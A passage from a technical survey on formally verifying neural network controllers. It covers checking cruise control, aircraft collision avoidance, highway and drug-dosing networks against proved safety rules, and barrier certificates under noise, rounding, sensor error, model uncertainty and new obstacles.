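The gap must also stay positive during the cycle. If v changes from negative to positive partway through, the gap is smallest at that moment, so the rule requires p − v²/(2a) to be positive.

For example, suppose the gap is 5 and v is −25. The state satisfies the invariant, since 625 is less than 1,000. With a = 0, the gap would shrink to 2.5 in one cycle, but the car would then need a gap of 3.125 to avoid a crash. The rule therefore requires a to be above about 21.6.

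### From the rule to a question about the network

A technique called ModelPlex translates the control envelope into an arithmetic formula that relates the current state to the chosen action. The specification for the network is then

invariant(x) → rule(x, π(x))

Teuber and colleagues prove that a network that meets this specification inherits the envelope's safety guarantee. The proof is again an induction over control cycles. If the state satisfies the invariant, the network picks an action that the envelope allows. The envelope's proof covers that action, so the next state also satisfies the invariant.

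The check itself is difficult because most open-loop verifiers accept only linear constraints, while the rule contains squares and many combinations of "and" and "or". Teuber and colleagues built a tool for ReLU networks, N³V, that works around this:

1. It encloses each nonlinear constraint between piecewise linear ones.
2. It divides the inputs into regions that do not overlap, each with its own list of forbidden outputs.
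3. An existing verifier, nnenum, searches each region for violations of the linear constraints.
4. For each violation, N³V finds the surrounding piece on which the network is linear. An SMT solver then decides whether this piece contains a violation of the original constraints.

The last step removes false alarms caused by the approximation. It is manageable because the solver works with one linear function instead of the whole network.

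On the cruise control network from the comparison with reachability tools, N³V found every region of forbidden decisions in 87 seconds. These regions made up about 3% of the inputs, and one decision near the state in the example above led to a crash. Teuber and colleagues retrained the network with more training runs starting in these regions, then checked it against the same formula. After two rounds, the only remaining violations were at gaps of at most 0.08 and speeds between −2 and 0.1. N³V took 124 seconds to prove that the network satisfied the formula everywhere else. The SMT solvers dReal, cvc5 and MathSAT had not finished checking either network after 12 hours.

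The rule must hold on the whole invariant, so even a small exception breaks the induction. Teuber and colleagues propose an emergency brake for these very small gaps, so the guarantee covers the network and the brake together. They also check only gaps of at most 100, and the theorem does not cover a trip once the gap exceeds that.

### Collision avoidance in the vertical direction

The main test of VerSAILLE uses networks for a version of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues had already used differential dynamic logic to prove a control envelope for this system safe, so Teuber and colleagues could reuse its rule and invariant.

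A separate network handles each previous advisory. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 ReLU neurons and chooses among nine advisories. The safety property is that following the advice never leads to a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The check covers relative heights up to 8,000 feet, vertical speeds up to 100 feet per second, and times to the possible collision between 6 and 40 seconds. It assumes that the intruder flies level and ignores the advisory "clear of conflict".

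| Previous advisory | Result | Total time | Time to first violation | Regions with violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 h | – | – |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 h | – | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.45 h | 0.04 h | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.18 h | 0.08 h | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.05 h | 0.97 h | 5,360 |
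| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.89 h | 0.36 h | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 3.66 h | 1.39 h | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.45 h | 0.53 h | 7,846 |

A network can break the rule and still be safe, because the rule may be stricter than necessary. But for each of the six unsafe networks, Teuber and colleagues give an encounter that ends in a near collision. In one, the pilot is following an advisory to climb when the network changes it to a descent, and the near collision follows six seconds later.

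The two positive results depend on the intruder flying level. When Teuber and colleagues let it climb or descend, they found near collisions for these two networks as well. The proof for "do not climb" also needed the exact check in N³V's last step, because the linear approximation alone produced false alarms.

### A car on a highway

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, applied the method to a car that follows another on a highway. The car in front may brake or accelerate at any time. The rule keeps enough distance for both cars to stop safely if the one in front brakes as hard as it can. The proof treats the speed limit, the braking power and the longest reaction time as symbols, so it holds for all their allowed values. KeYmaera X checks the proof in less than a minute.

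Checking the networks took much longer, and neither of the two passed. For the first, N³V took 3.6 hours to list 14,917 regions with forbidden decisions. The simulator used in training rarely made the car in front brake hard. In 1,000 simulated runs in which that car did brake hard, the car controlled by the network crashed 996 times, although every run started in a state from which braking would have prevented the crash.

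Prebet and colleagues then trained a smaller network, with two layers of 16 neurons, in traffic where the other cars often braked suddenly. It had no crashes in 1,000 test runs, but N³V found 11,059 regions with forbidden decisions in 1.9 hours. Simulations started from those regions produced thousands of crashes.

A network that fails the check can still be useful, because the formula also works as a run-time monitor. When Prebet and colleagues replaced each forbidden action of the first network with braking, its crashes in the 1,000 hard-braking runs fell from 996 to zero.

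These proofs treat the network's arithmetic as exact, an assumption that Teuber, Lohar and Beckert drop in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (2025).

### A safe limit for an antibiotic

In Vancomycert, Sirman and colleagues divide the work in the same way, but they derive the rule themselves and prove it in the proof assistant Rocq instead of starting from an existing control envelope.

They use a one-compartment model, which treats the body as a single well-mixed volume V. A dose D of the drug produces this concentration after time t:

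C(D, t) = D · kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

The body absorbs the drug at rate kₐ and eliminates it at rate kₑ. The concentration rises to a peak at t = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ) and then falls. The height of the peak is KD, where D is the dose and K depends only on the patient's constants.

The invariant is that the concentration c is at most the safe limit, c_safe. If f(c) is the dose the network chooses at concentration c, the rule is

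c + K·f(c) ≤ c_safe

Suppose kₐ is 1 per hour, kₑ is 0.1 per hour and V is 50 litres. Then K is about 0.0155, so a dose of 1,000 mg adds at most 15.5 mg per litre. If the limit were 30 mg per litre and the patient's concentration were 20, the network could give at most about 646 mg.

The proof in Rocq is an induction over doses. Suppose the concentration has stayed within the limit until the next dose is due, and is now c. The theorem assumes that doses are far enough apart for each one to reach its peak before the next, so the contributions of all earlier doses are falling. They add up to at most c from now on, and the new dose adds at most K·f(c). By the rule, the total stays within the limit until the following dose. This argument covers every moment between doses, not only those when the network computes a dose.

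The rule is linear in the network's input and output, so an ordinary open-loop verifier can check it. The specification language Vehicle translates one description of the rule into queries for the verifier Marabou and assumptions for the Rocq proof. The network has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 ReLU neurons, and takes drug concentration, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight as inputs. The check covers patients aged 18 to 89 who weigh 50 to 100 kg, with temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C and white cell counts from 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre.

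At the limit, the rule allows no dose, but the network's output is always slightly positive. Sirman and colleagues therefore require only that the dose be below a small threshold in the top 1% of the concentration range, and they count such a dose as zero. The proof would apply to a real device only if the device also treated these doses as zero.

The Rocq theorem holds for all suitable values of the patient's constants, but Marabou checks the network for one set of values at a time. The volume V is one of these constants, so it stays fixed within a single check, although it varies with age and weight in the simulation that produced the training data. The theorem counts only the doses that the network gives. Accounting for drug already in the blood at the start would require a small extension of the proof, which should be easy if that amount only declines.

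Vancomycert demonstrates the method but is far from ready for patients. The training data come from 50 simulated patients whose doses followed a simple rule, and Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well the network treats infections. The safety property sets only an upper limit, so a network that never gave the drug would satisfy it. The model describes oral doses, but doctors give vancomycin by infusion for bloodstream infections because the gut absorbs very little of it. Rocq accepts Marabou's answer as an axiom, so an error in Marabou could invalidate the result.

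### Compared with learning a certificate

The main advantage over a learned certificate is that the proved rule can be reused after retraining. It stays valid as long as the plant and the region stay the same, so only the network check has to run again. A learned certificate may no longer be valid, because its flow condition contains the old network. A failed check is also more informative than a failed search for a certificate, because it identifies states and decisions that engineers can use for retraining.

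However, the rule can reject a safe network. Suppose the controller in the running example outputs −3 tanh(x) up to |x| = 1.2 and 0 beyond that. Every trajectory that starts with |x| ≤ 1 moves towards 0 or stays there, so the system is safe. But at x = 1.5 the rule requires an input of at most −1.5 and the network outputs 0, so it fails the check. A certificate fitted to this network could put its barrier at |x| = 1.1 instead.

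A larger region allows more actions at each state, because more successors count as safe, but the network must then output an allowed action at more states, including some it may never reach. The cruise control region extends to the last moment when the car can still brake in time. This makes the rule as permissive as possible near a collision, but the check then also covers situations that a careful driver would avoid.

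The method also needs someone to find the invariant and prove the rule. This was feasible for cars and aircraft because engineers already understand braking distances and climb rates. A legged robot has no comparably simple description of its safe states, so a learned certificate may be the only practical option.

Automation is starting to reduce this effort. *CESAR* (2023) automatically computes control envelopes, for example the conditions under which a train may accelerate and still stop in time. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) connects the language model GPT-5 to KeYmaera X. The model proposes a proof and KeYmaera X checks it. If the proof fails, the model tries again using a summary of its failed attempts.

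The system proved all five case studies, none of which KeYmaera X could prove with its built-in automation. One of them, a cooling system for a nuclear power plant, had taken a human expert three days to prove. When the problem statement left out the control rule and some starting assumptions, the system found a correct rule in four of the five cases. None of the case studies contains a neural network, but they produce the kind of rules that VerSAILLE needs as its starting point.

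## Noise, rounding, model error and changed surroundings

A barrier certificate proves safety for a model, which assumes that the plant follows its equations exactly, that the controller reads the true state, that the installed network computes the same function as the verified one, and that the unsafe set never changes. Real machines violate all of these assumptions to some degree. A small violation often uses up only part of the slack in the flow condition, but random noise can change what kind of guarantee is possible, and a new obstacle can invalidate the certificate.

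### Disturbances with a known limit

Suppose an unknown push w acts on the plant, so that ẋ = f(x, π(x)) + w. The push may change at any moment, but its size never exceeds W. The flow condition must now hold for every allowed push:

∇B(x) · (f(x, π(x)) + w) < 0 for every x with B(x) = 0 and every |w| ≤ W

The worst push points along the gradient, so the condition amounts to

∇B(x) · f(x, π(x)) < −W |∇B(x)|

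In the running example, the state moves inwards at a speed of 1.215 at x = 1.5, so the certificate x² − 2.25 still proves safety for all time under any disturbance smaller than that. Repeated disturbances may push the state as far as the barrier, but the flow condition still holds there.

A barrier placed elsewhere can tolerate a larger disturbance. The inward speed at |x| = c is 3 tanh(c) − c, which peaks at about 1.303 when c is about 1.15. No certificate can tolerate more than this, because a constant disturbance above 1.303 drives every starting state past 2.

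The step condition must likewise hold for every possible next state. For discrete time, Alavi and colleagues state that a system is safe under every allowed disturbance if and only if it has a k-inductive certificate that covers all of them.

### Random disturbances

Some disturbances have no sharp limit. Strong gusts of wind are rare, for example, but no particular speed is the maximum. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* introduced a version of the method that bounds the probability of ever becoming unsafe. In discrete time it uses a function B on a different scale, with the threshold at 1 instead of 0:

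- B(x) ≥ 0 for every state x
- B(x) ≥ 1 for every x in Xᵤ
- B(x) ≤ γ for every x in X₀
- E[B(x⁺) | x] ≤ B(x) for every x outside Xᵤ

The last line means that B does not increase on average from one step to the next. The chance of ever becoming unsafe is then at most γ. To see why, we can imagine a large number of runs and freeze each one at the moment it becomes unsafe. The average of B over all runs starts at γ or less and never rises. B is at least 1 on every frozen run and at least 0 on every other run, so the share of frozen runs is at most γ after any number of steps.

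For example, suppose each step multiplies the state by either 0.5 or 1.2, with equal probability. The state starts between −0.2 and 0.2, and its size must stay below 2. On average, x² shrinks by a factor of 0.845 per step, so B(x) = x²/4 meets the conditions with γ = 0.01. The function |x/2|³ meets them too and lowers the bound to 0.001.

Noise that never fades breaks the last condition. Let x⁺ = 0.5x + w, where w is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 0.004. With B(x) = x²/4, the expected next value is 0.25B(x) + 0.001. At x = 0, B is 0, so it can only rise. The condition must therefore allow an average rise of c = 0.001 per step, and the chance of becoming unsafe within N steps is at most

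γ + cN

With γ = 0.01, this bound is 0.11 after 100 steps. After 1,000 steps it is 1.01, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

The bound is very loose here, since the state's long-run standard deviation is about 0.073, which puts the unsafe set 27 standard deviations away. But even a better certificate could not give a useful bound for all time. From every safe state, the noise has at least a tiny probability p > 0 of pushing the state past 2 in a single step, so the chance of staying safe for N steps is at most (1 − p)ᴺ, which tends to 0. A useful bound for all time requires either noise that fades near the target, as in the multiplication example, or bounded noise, so that the system can reach a set of states that no allowed noise can push it out of.

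B may also rise in a single step, as long as it does not rise on average over k steps. Zhi and colleagues prove that the bound for all time is then kγ + k(k − 1)c/2, which is 0.021 for k = 2 and the values above. When k = 2, the values of B at even steps form one sequence that never rises on average, and the values at odd steps form another. The first starts at γ or less and the second at γ + c or less, so their bounds add up to 2γ + c.

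A system can also combine random noise with choices that have no known probabilities, such as another driver's actions. The expected value must then allow for the worst choice, which makes it hard to compute. *Characterization of Safety in Stochastic Difference Inclusions using Barrier Functions* (2025) therefore derives simpler conditions for such systems when the barrier function is concave.

### Certainty first, probability second

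Zhi and colleagues combine the two kinds of proof in UniQQ, a tool for neural network controllers. The noise affects the sensors, so the controller computes its action from x + δ while the plant continues from the true state x. The tool first looks for a neural certificate that satisfies the step condition for every allowed δ. If it finds none, it looks for one that bounds the probability of safety over all time. If that bound is too weak to be useful, it bounds the probability over a finite horizon instead.

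They tested it on four control tasks, adding uniform noise between −r and r to each measured coordinate. The table shows the largest noise level at which they proved safety with certainty and the next level they tried.

| Task | Proved safe up to | Next level tried | Failed simulations at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | r = 0.01, with k = 2 | r = 0.03 | 207 |
| Pendulum | no noise | r = 0.01 | 675 |
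| Cart with a rotating weight | r = 0.02, with k = 2 | r = 0.04 | 1,113 |
| B1 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | 43 |

Some simulated runs became unsafe at the levels in the third column, so no proof of certain safety can exist at those levels. For the two systems marked k = 2, no simulated run became unsafe, but the search for an ordinary certificate failed. A search for a 2-inductive certificate succeeded.

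For the probabilistic bounds, training a function to satisfy the conditions is not enough, because the function that equals 1 everywhere satisfies them all with γ = 1 but proves only that the probability of safety is at least 0. Zhi and colleagues therefore simulate the system from sampled starting states and add a training penalty wherever the certified bound is lower than the observed frequency of safe runs. This improved the lower bounds by 47.5%, which the paper's introduction gives as the maximum and its results section as the average. The simulations only guide the training, so they cannot make a bound false. The plotted bounds are averages over 10,000 starting states, and the bound for an individual state can be much weaker.

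One of the finite-horizon formulas, an exponential bound that appears to stay useful over very long horizons, needs a correction. A system that becomes unsafe with probability p in each step satisfies the printed conditions if B is 0 while the system is safe and 1 afterwards. For one choice of constants, the formula then gives a probability of safety of at least 1 − 1.12p over any horizon. The true probability over N steps is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is below that bound after two steps if p is small. The linear bound γ + cN does not have this problem. The printed conditions for an upper bound on the probability of safety contradict each other because B must grow on average until the system becomes unsafe, yet be smaller on unsafe states than on initial ones.

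### Controllers with random weights

The randomness can also come from the controller. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a fixed number, so it can represent uncertainty in its output. A controller of this kind draws a new set of weights each time it computes an action.

Suppose the controller in the running example is u = −k tanh(x), where k is Gaussian with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5. At x = 1.5, the state moves inwards only if k is above 1.66. Smaller values move it out across the barrier, and a long run of them is possible under a Gaussian distribution. If the controller discards draws outside the range from 1.7 to 4.3, which make up fewer than one in a hundred, x² − 2.25 is a valid certificate again.

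Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, apply this idea to whole networks in discrete time. They allow each weight to differ from its mean by at most ε and search for a set that is invariant under every sequence of allowed weights. A second, ordinary network defines the set and so serves as B. They train it in the usual counterexample loop, with mixed-integer programming as the verifier. The solver looks for a state in the set and allowed weights that lead out of the set, letting each neuron's input take any value between those for the smallest and largest allowed weights. The training data can also include random states, labelled by whether simulations from them became unsafe. After each success, they increase ε and repeat the search.

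Retraining on counterexamples increased the search's successes from one of six controllers to four, and adding the labelled random states increased them to all six.

*Safety Verification of Nonlinear Systems with Bayesian Neural Network Controllers*, a follow-up by Zeng, Yang and colleagues, reverses the order of the search. The method first fits a polynomial p to the network with average weights, then looks for a barrier certificate that holds for every control input between p(x) − r and p(x) + r, with r as large as possible. This is the bounded-disturbance condition again, with the disturbance acting on the input. Finally, the method draws up to 5,000 weight vectors, puts a small box around each one, and keeps the boxes in which every network stays within this band. The proof is sound even if the polynomial doesn't fit the network closely, because the last step compares the networks with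 the band directly.

The table compares the two methods on the same controllers. Each probability is the chance that a random draw of all the weights falls in the verified set. The times are for Lechner and colleagues' search with labelled random states. In the rows marked "all layers", the first layer is random too.

| Controller | Largest ε, Lechner | Time, Lechner | Probability, Lechner | Probability, Zeng |
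|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable linear system | 2σ | 760 s | 45% | 93% |
| Same, all layers | 0.5σ | 96 s | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 90% |
| Pendulum | 2σ | 40 s | 45% | 96% |
| Same, all layers | 1.5σ | 877 s | 9.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 82% |
| Collision avoidance | 2σ | 154 s | 9% | 99% |
| Same, all layers | 1.5σ | 225 s | 7.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | 95% |

The tiny probabilities come from multiplying over many weights. A Gaussian weight lies within half a standard deviation of its mean 38.3% of the time, so the probability that 97 independent weights all do is 0.383⁹⁷, or about 3.6 × 10⁻⁴¹. A controller that drew all its weights together and rejected bad draws would in practice never find an acceptable set. It could draw each weight separately from its allowed interval, but it would then lose most of the variation that the Bayesian network was meant to express. A union of many small boxes avoids this loss because it can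 follow the shape of the safe region.

Zeng and colleagues also verified six nonlinear systems with up to seven state variables, and each verified set had a probability of at least 95%. The controllers were small, with 16 hidden neurons. Their theorem applies to continuous time and covers trajectories only while they stay in the region under study.

### Rounding in the controller

Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits. In the running example, an error in the seventh digit is negligible compared with the slack of 1.215 in the controller's output. But rounding errors can be larger. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which evaluates to 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. If a controller computed this sum and doubled it, its single- and double-precision outputs would differ by 2, which is more than the slack.

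The order of the additions also affects the result, and it can differ between processors or even between runs on the same one, so one trained network can compute several slightly different functions. Most verifiers analyse an exact-arithmetic version of the network that is never actually run. According to *TAO* (2025), the resulting proofs can certify networks that fail in floating-point arithmetic.

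The remedy is to prove a bound E on the difference between the exact output and any output the installed network can produce. The verifier then treats this difference as a disturbance on the control input. For the running example, any E below 1.215 is enough.

Computing a useful E for a large network can be difficult. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) reports that GPUPoly, a verifier that accounts for rounding, could certify almost nothing on four of five networks with a single-precision analysis. It still lost most of its certificates on three networks with a double-precision analysis. These certificates are for networks in isolation, so they do not show how much slack a typical control loop has.

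Rounding is more dangerous when a network chooses between separate actions, as the collision avoidance networks do. If "climb" and "descend" have almost equal scores, an error in the seventh digit can switch the advice. This changes the control input by more than any modest E covers, so the verifier must show that both actions are safe wherever their scores are that close.

Control engineers dealt with finite precision before neural controllers became common. *Automated Formal Synthesis of Digital Controllers for State-Space Physical Plants* (2017) constructs digital controllers that remain safe despite rounding and time-discretization errors.

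### Sensors and cameras

A sensor error changes the network's input. Suppose the controller in the running example receives x + e instead of x. At x = 1.5 it outputs −3 tanh(1.5 + e), and the state moves inwards as long as tanh(1.5 + e) is above 0.5, which is true for every e above −0.95. A reading that is too high does no harm there, because the controller then pushes harder. By symmetry, the certificate still holds for any error of size up to 0.95.

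Different errors use up the same slack. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.3, the controller's push at the barrier may be as low as 2.50, and the certificate then tolerates a disturbance of only 1.00 instead of 1.215. An engineer who checked each error separately could approve an unsafe combination.

Cameras are harder to handle because no formula gives the image for each state. A model g that maps a state to an image can stand in for the camera, as in the taxiing analysis by Cai and colleagues. The control input is then π(g(x)), a function of the state, so state-based methods apply again.

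Recent papers differ mainly in how they build g. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses a generative model with a second input z for conditions such as lighting and weather. A proof must then cover every allowed z. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) omits this input because it can add variation that real images do not have. Its model learns to reproduce the parts of the image that affect the controller's action. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) builds the image from geometric transformations, for which it can compute guaranteed bounds.

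The last two methods use reachability analysis. A barrier certificate could use the same models, since the flow condition needs only bounds on π(g(x, z)) near the barrier. The weak point of both approaches is how closely g matches the real camera. In the running example, the proof would still hold for the real camera if the real image always changed the controller's output at the barrier by less than 1.215. Tests on recorded images can make this plausible but cannot prove it for every patch of dirt on the lens or every angle of the sun.

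*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) raises a different objection, that methods approximating the camera check a finished controller but do not help train a safer one.

### Plants that are not fully known

If the equations of the plant are right but a constant is uncertain, the flow condition can cover a range of values for that constant. If the plant in the running example is ẋ = ax + u, the flow condition at x = 1.5 requires 1.5a to be below 2.715, so the barrier x² − 2.25 is valid for every a below 1.81. The proof would still hold if the true growth rate were 80% higher than the model's value of 1.

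Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, start with less information. They assume that the system has the form

x⁺ = A D(x)

where D(x) is a known list of possible terms and the matrix A is unknown. The list may contain terms that the system does not use, but it must contain every term that it does use. They record one trajectory and put the successive states in a matrix X₁, and the values of D at the states before them in a matrix D₀. Then X₁ = A D₀. If the rows of D₀ are linearly independent, some matrix Q satisfies D₀Q = I, and so A = X₁Q. This recovers the system exactly, and an SMT solver can check a neural certificate against it in the usual learning loop.

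The engineer knows the neural controller, so the network's output can be one of the terms in D. With a 0.1 hold, the running example has the form x⁺ = a₁x + a₂ tanh(x), so two recorded steps are enough to find both coefficients.

Their certificates are k-inductive in a slightly different sense from the one described earlier. B may rise by up to ε in one step, but after k steps it must be no higher than at the start. In between, it can reach at most (k − 1)ε, so B must exceed this value on the unsafe set. A state with B slightly above 0 is therefore acceptable for a few steps.

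Wooding and colleagues demonstrate the method on three nonlinear systems using data without noise, but small errors in the data can grow. Suppose an engineer records the steps from x = 1 and x = 0.865 in the running example and misreads each result by up to 0.001. After solving for a₁ and a₂, the engineer's prediction for the successor of x = 1.5 can be off by 0.0125, more than 12 times the reading error. The true successor is 1.372 and must not exceed 1.5, so the prediction stays within the limit. A reading error of 0.01 could leave almost no margin. With noisy data, the proof must cover every matrix A that fits the measurements.

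A term missing from the model is worse than a noisy reading, because the recorded trajectory may never reach the states where that term matters. For example, data from a slow test run will not show friction that appears only at high speed.

A neural network can also model the plant. *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* (Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues, 2022) studies systems in which a network predicts the next state and Gaussian noise is added to the prediction. If the controller is also a network, the two form one larger network. The method divides the safe set into regions, encloses the network between linear functions on each region, and uses sum-of-squares programming to find a polynomial barrier function B.

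Their guarantee is the bound γ + cN, so it covers a finite number of steps. They also prove that B needs a degree of at least 2 to be useful, because a linear function that is never negative on the whole space has to be constant, and a constant that is at least 1 on the unsafe set gives no information. The safety proof is about the learned model, and it applies to the real plant only if the Gaussian noise correctly describes the model's prediction error.

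### New obstacles

When an obstacle appears after deployment, the unsafe set grows. The flow condition does not involve the unsafe set, so the old certificate remains valid if B is positive on all the new unsafe states. In the running example, x² − 2.25 still works if states with |x| ≥ 1.7 become unsafe. If the unsafe set begins at |x| = 1.3 instead, that certificate fails, but changing the constant gives a valid one, x² − 1.44.

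Lv and colleagues use the same principle for neural certificates in discrete time. They draw a box around the new obstacle, called the repair region, and keep the old controller and certificate outside it. Inside the box they need a local certificate B₂, which must be at most 0 wherever the system can enter and positive on the obstacle. They look for it in three stages, moving on only if the previous stage fails:

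1. Keep the controller and all but the last layer of an existing certificate. An affine map moves and stretches the box onto the region for which that certificate was trained, so that its hidden layers can be reused. A linear programme then finds suitable weights for the last layer.
2. Adjust the controller inside the box as well. The linear programme measures the total violation that remains, and gradient descent changes the controller to reduce it.
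3. Train a new controller and certificate for the box.

The linear programme checks the conditions only at grid points, with a Lipschitz margin at each one that covers the states in between.

Two valid certificates do not automatically make a valid combination, because a step that crosses the edge of the box starts under one and ends under the other. Lv and colleagues use B outside the box and αB₂ inside it, where α is a positive constant. Writing λ and λ₂ for the constants in the two step conditions, they require

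α · max B₂ (just after entering) ≤ λ · min B (just before entering)

max B (just after leaving) ≤ αλ₂ · min B₂ (just before leaving)

These inequalities extend the step condition to every crossing. For example, suppose B is between −2 and −0.5 just before the state enters the box, and B₂ is at most −0.2 just after. With λ = 0.5, the first inequality requires −0.2α ≤ −1, so α must be at least 5. Suppose also that B₂ can be as low as −0.4 just before the state leaves. With α = 5 and λ₂ = 0.5, B must then be at most −1 at every state the system can reach just after leaving. A larger α makes the first inequality easier to satisfy and the second harder.

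The full border condition is stronger than safety requires. The induction only needs B₂ to be at most 0 after every entry and B to be at most 0 after every exit, so a safe repair can fail the full condition.

The states near the border are also hard to find. Lv and colleagues compute them with a reachability tool, and the result must cover crossings at any future time for the proof to hold over an infinite horizon. The certificates can be used to avoid this difficulty. Every state that the system reaches outside the box has B ≤ 0, so it is enough to compute one step from all states outside the box with B ≤ 0. The same method works with B₂ for the states that leave the box.

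The method was tested on four small control tasks, with five obstacles added to each in turn. The table compares it with retraining the controller and certificate for the whole state space, under a two-hour limit.

| Task | Retraining, first obstacle | Repair, first obstacle | Repair, third obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1,516 s | 68 s | 14 s |
| B2 | 1,310 s | 50 s | 11 s |
| Mountain car | 1,114 s | 322 s | 29 s |
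| Pendulum | failed | 932 s | 86 s |

Repair succeeded in every case, while retraining failed on the second and third obstacles in all four tasks. Where retraining succeeded, repair was 17.3 times as fast on average, but that average comes from only three cases, with ratios of 22, 26 and 3.5. After five obstacles, the repaired controllers earned on average 16.2% less reward than the original ones.

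Later repairs are faster because they can start from the previous local certificate. On the mountain car and the pendulum, the first two stages always timed out when they started from the original certificate. The size of the box also affects whether a repair is found and how long it takes. For the third obstacle on the mountain car, 0.6 times the usual margin around the obstacle left no solution, the usual margin took 12 seconds, and 1.4 times the margin required local retraining, which alone took 403 seconds.

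Lv and colleagues also compared repair with a shield, which overrides dangerous actions at run time, much like a safety filter. Over 200 runs of B1 with three obstacles, the shield intervened 1,354 times, and 3% of the runs failed. The shield took 573 seconds of computing time in total, compared with 96 seconds for the three repairs.

A shield is still useful because it can act as soon as the sensors detect an obstacle. The first repair took between 50 seconds and 15 minutes. Until a repair finishes, the system has no valid certificate for its new surroundings, so it must stop, stay away from the obstacle, or rely on some other protection. The repair also depends on the perception system for the obstacle's position, so the proof does not cover obstacles that the sensors miss or misplace.
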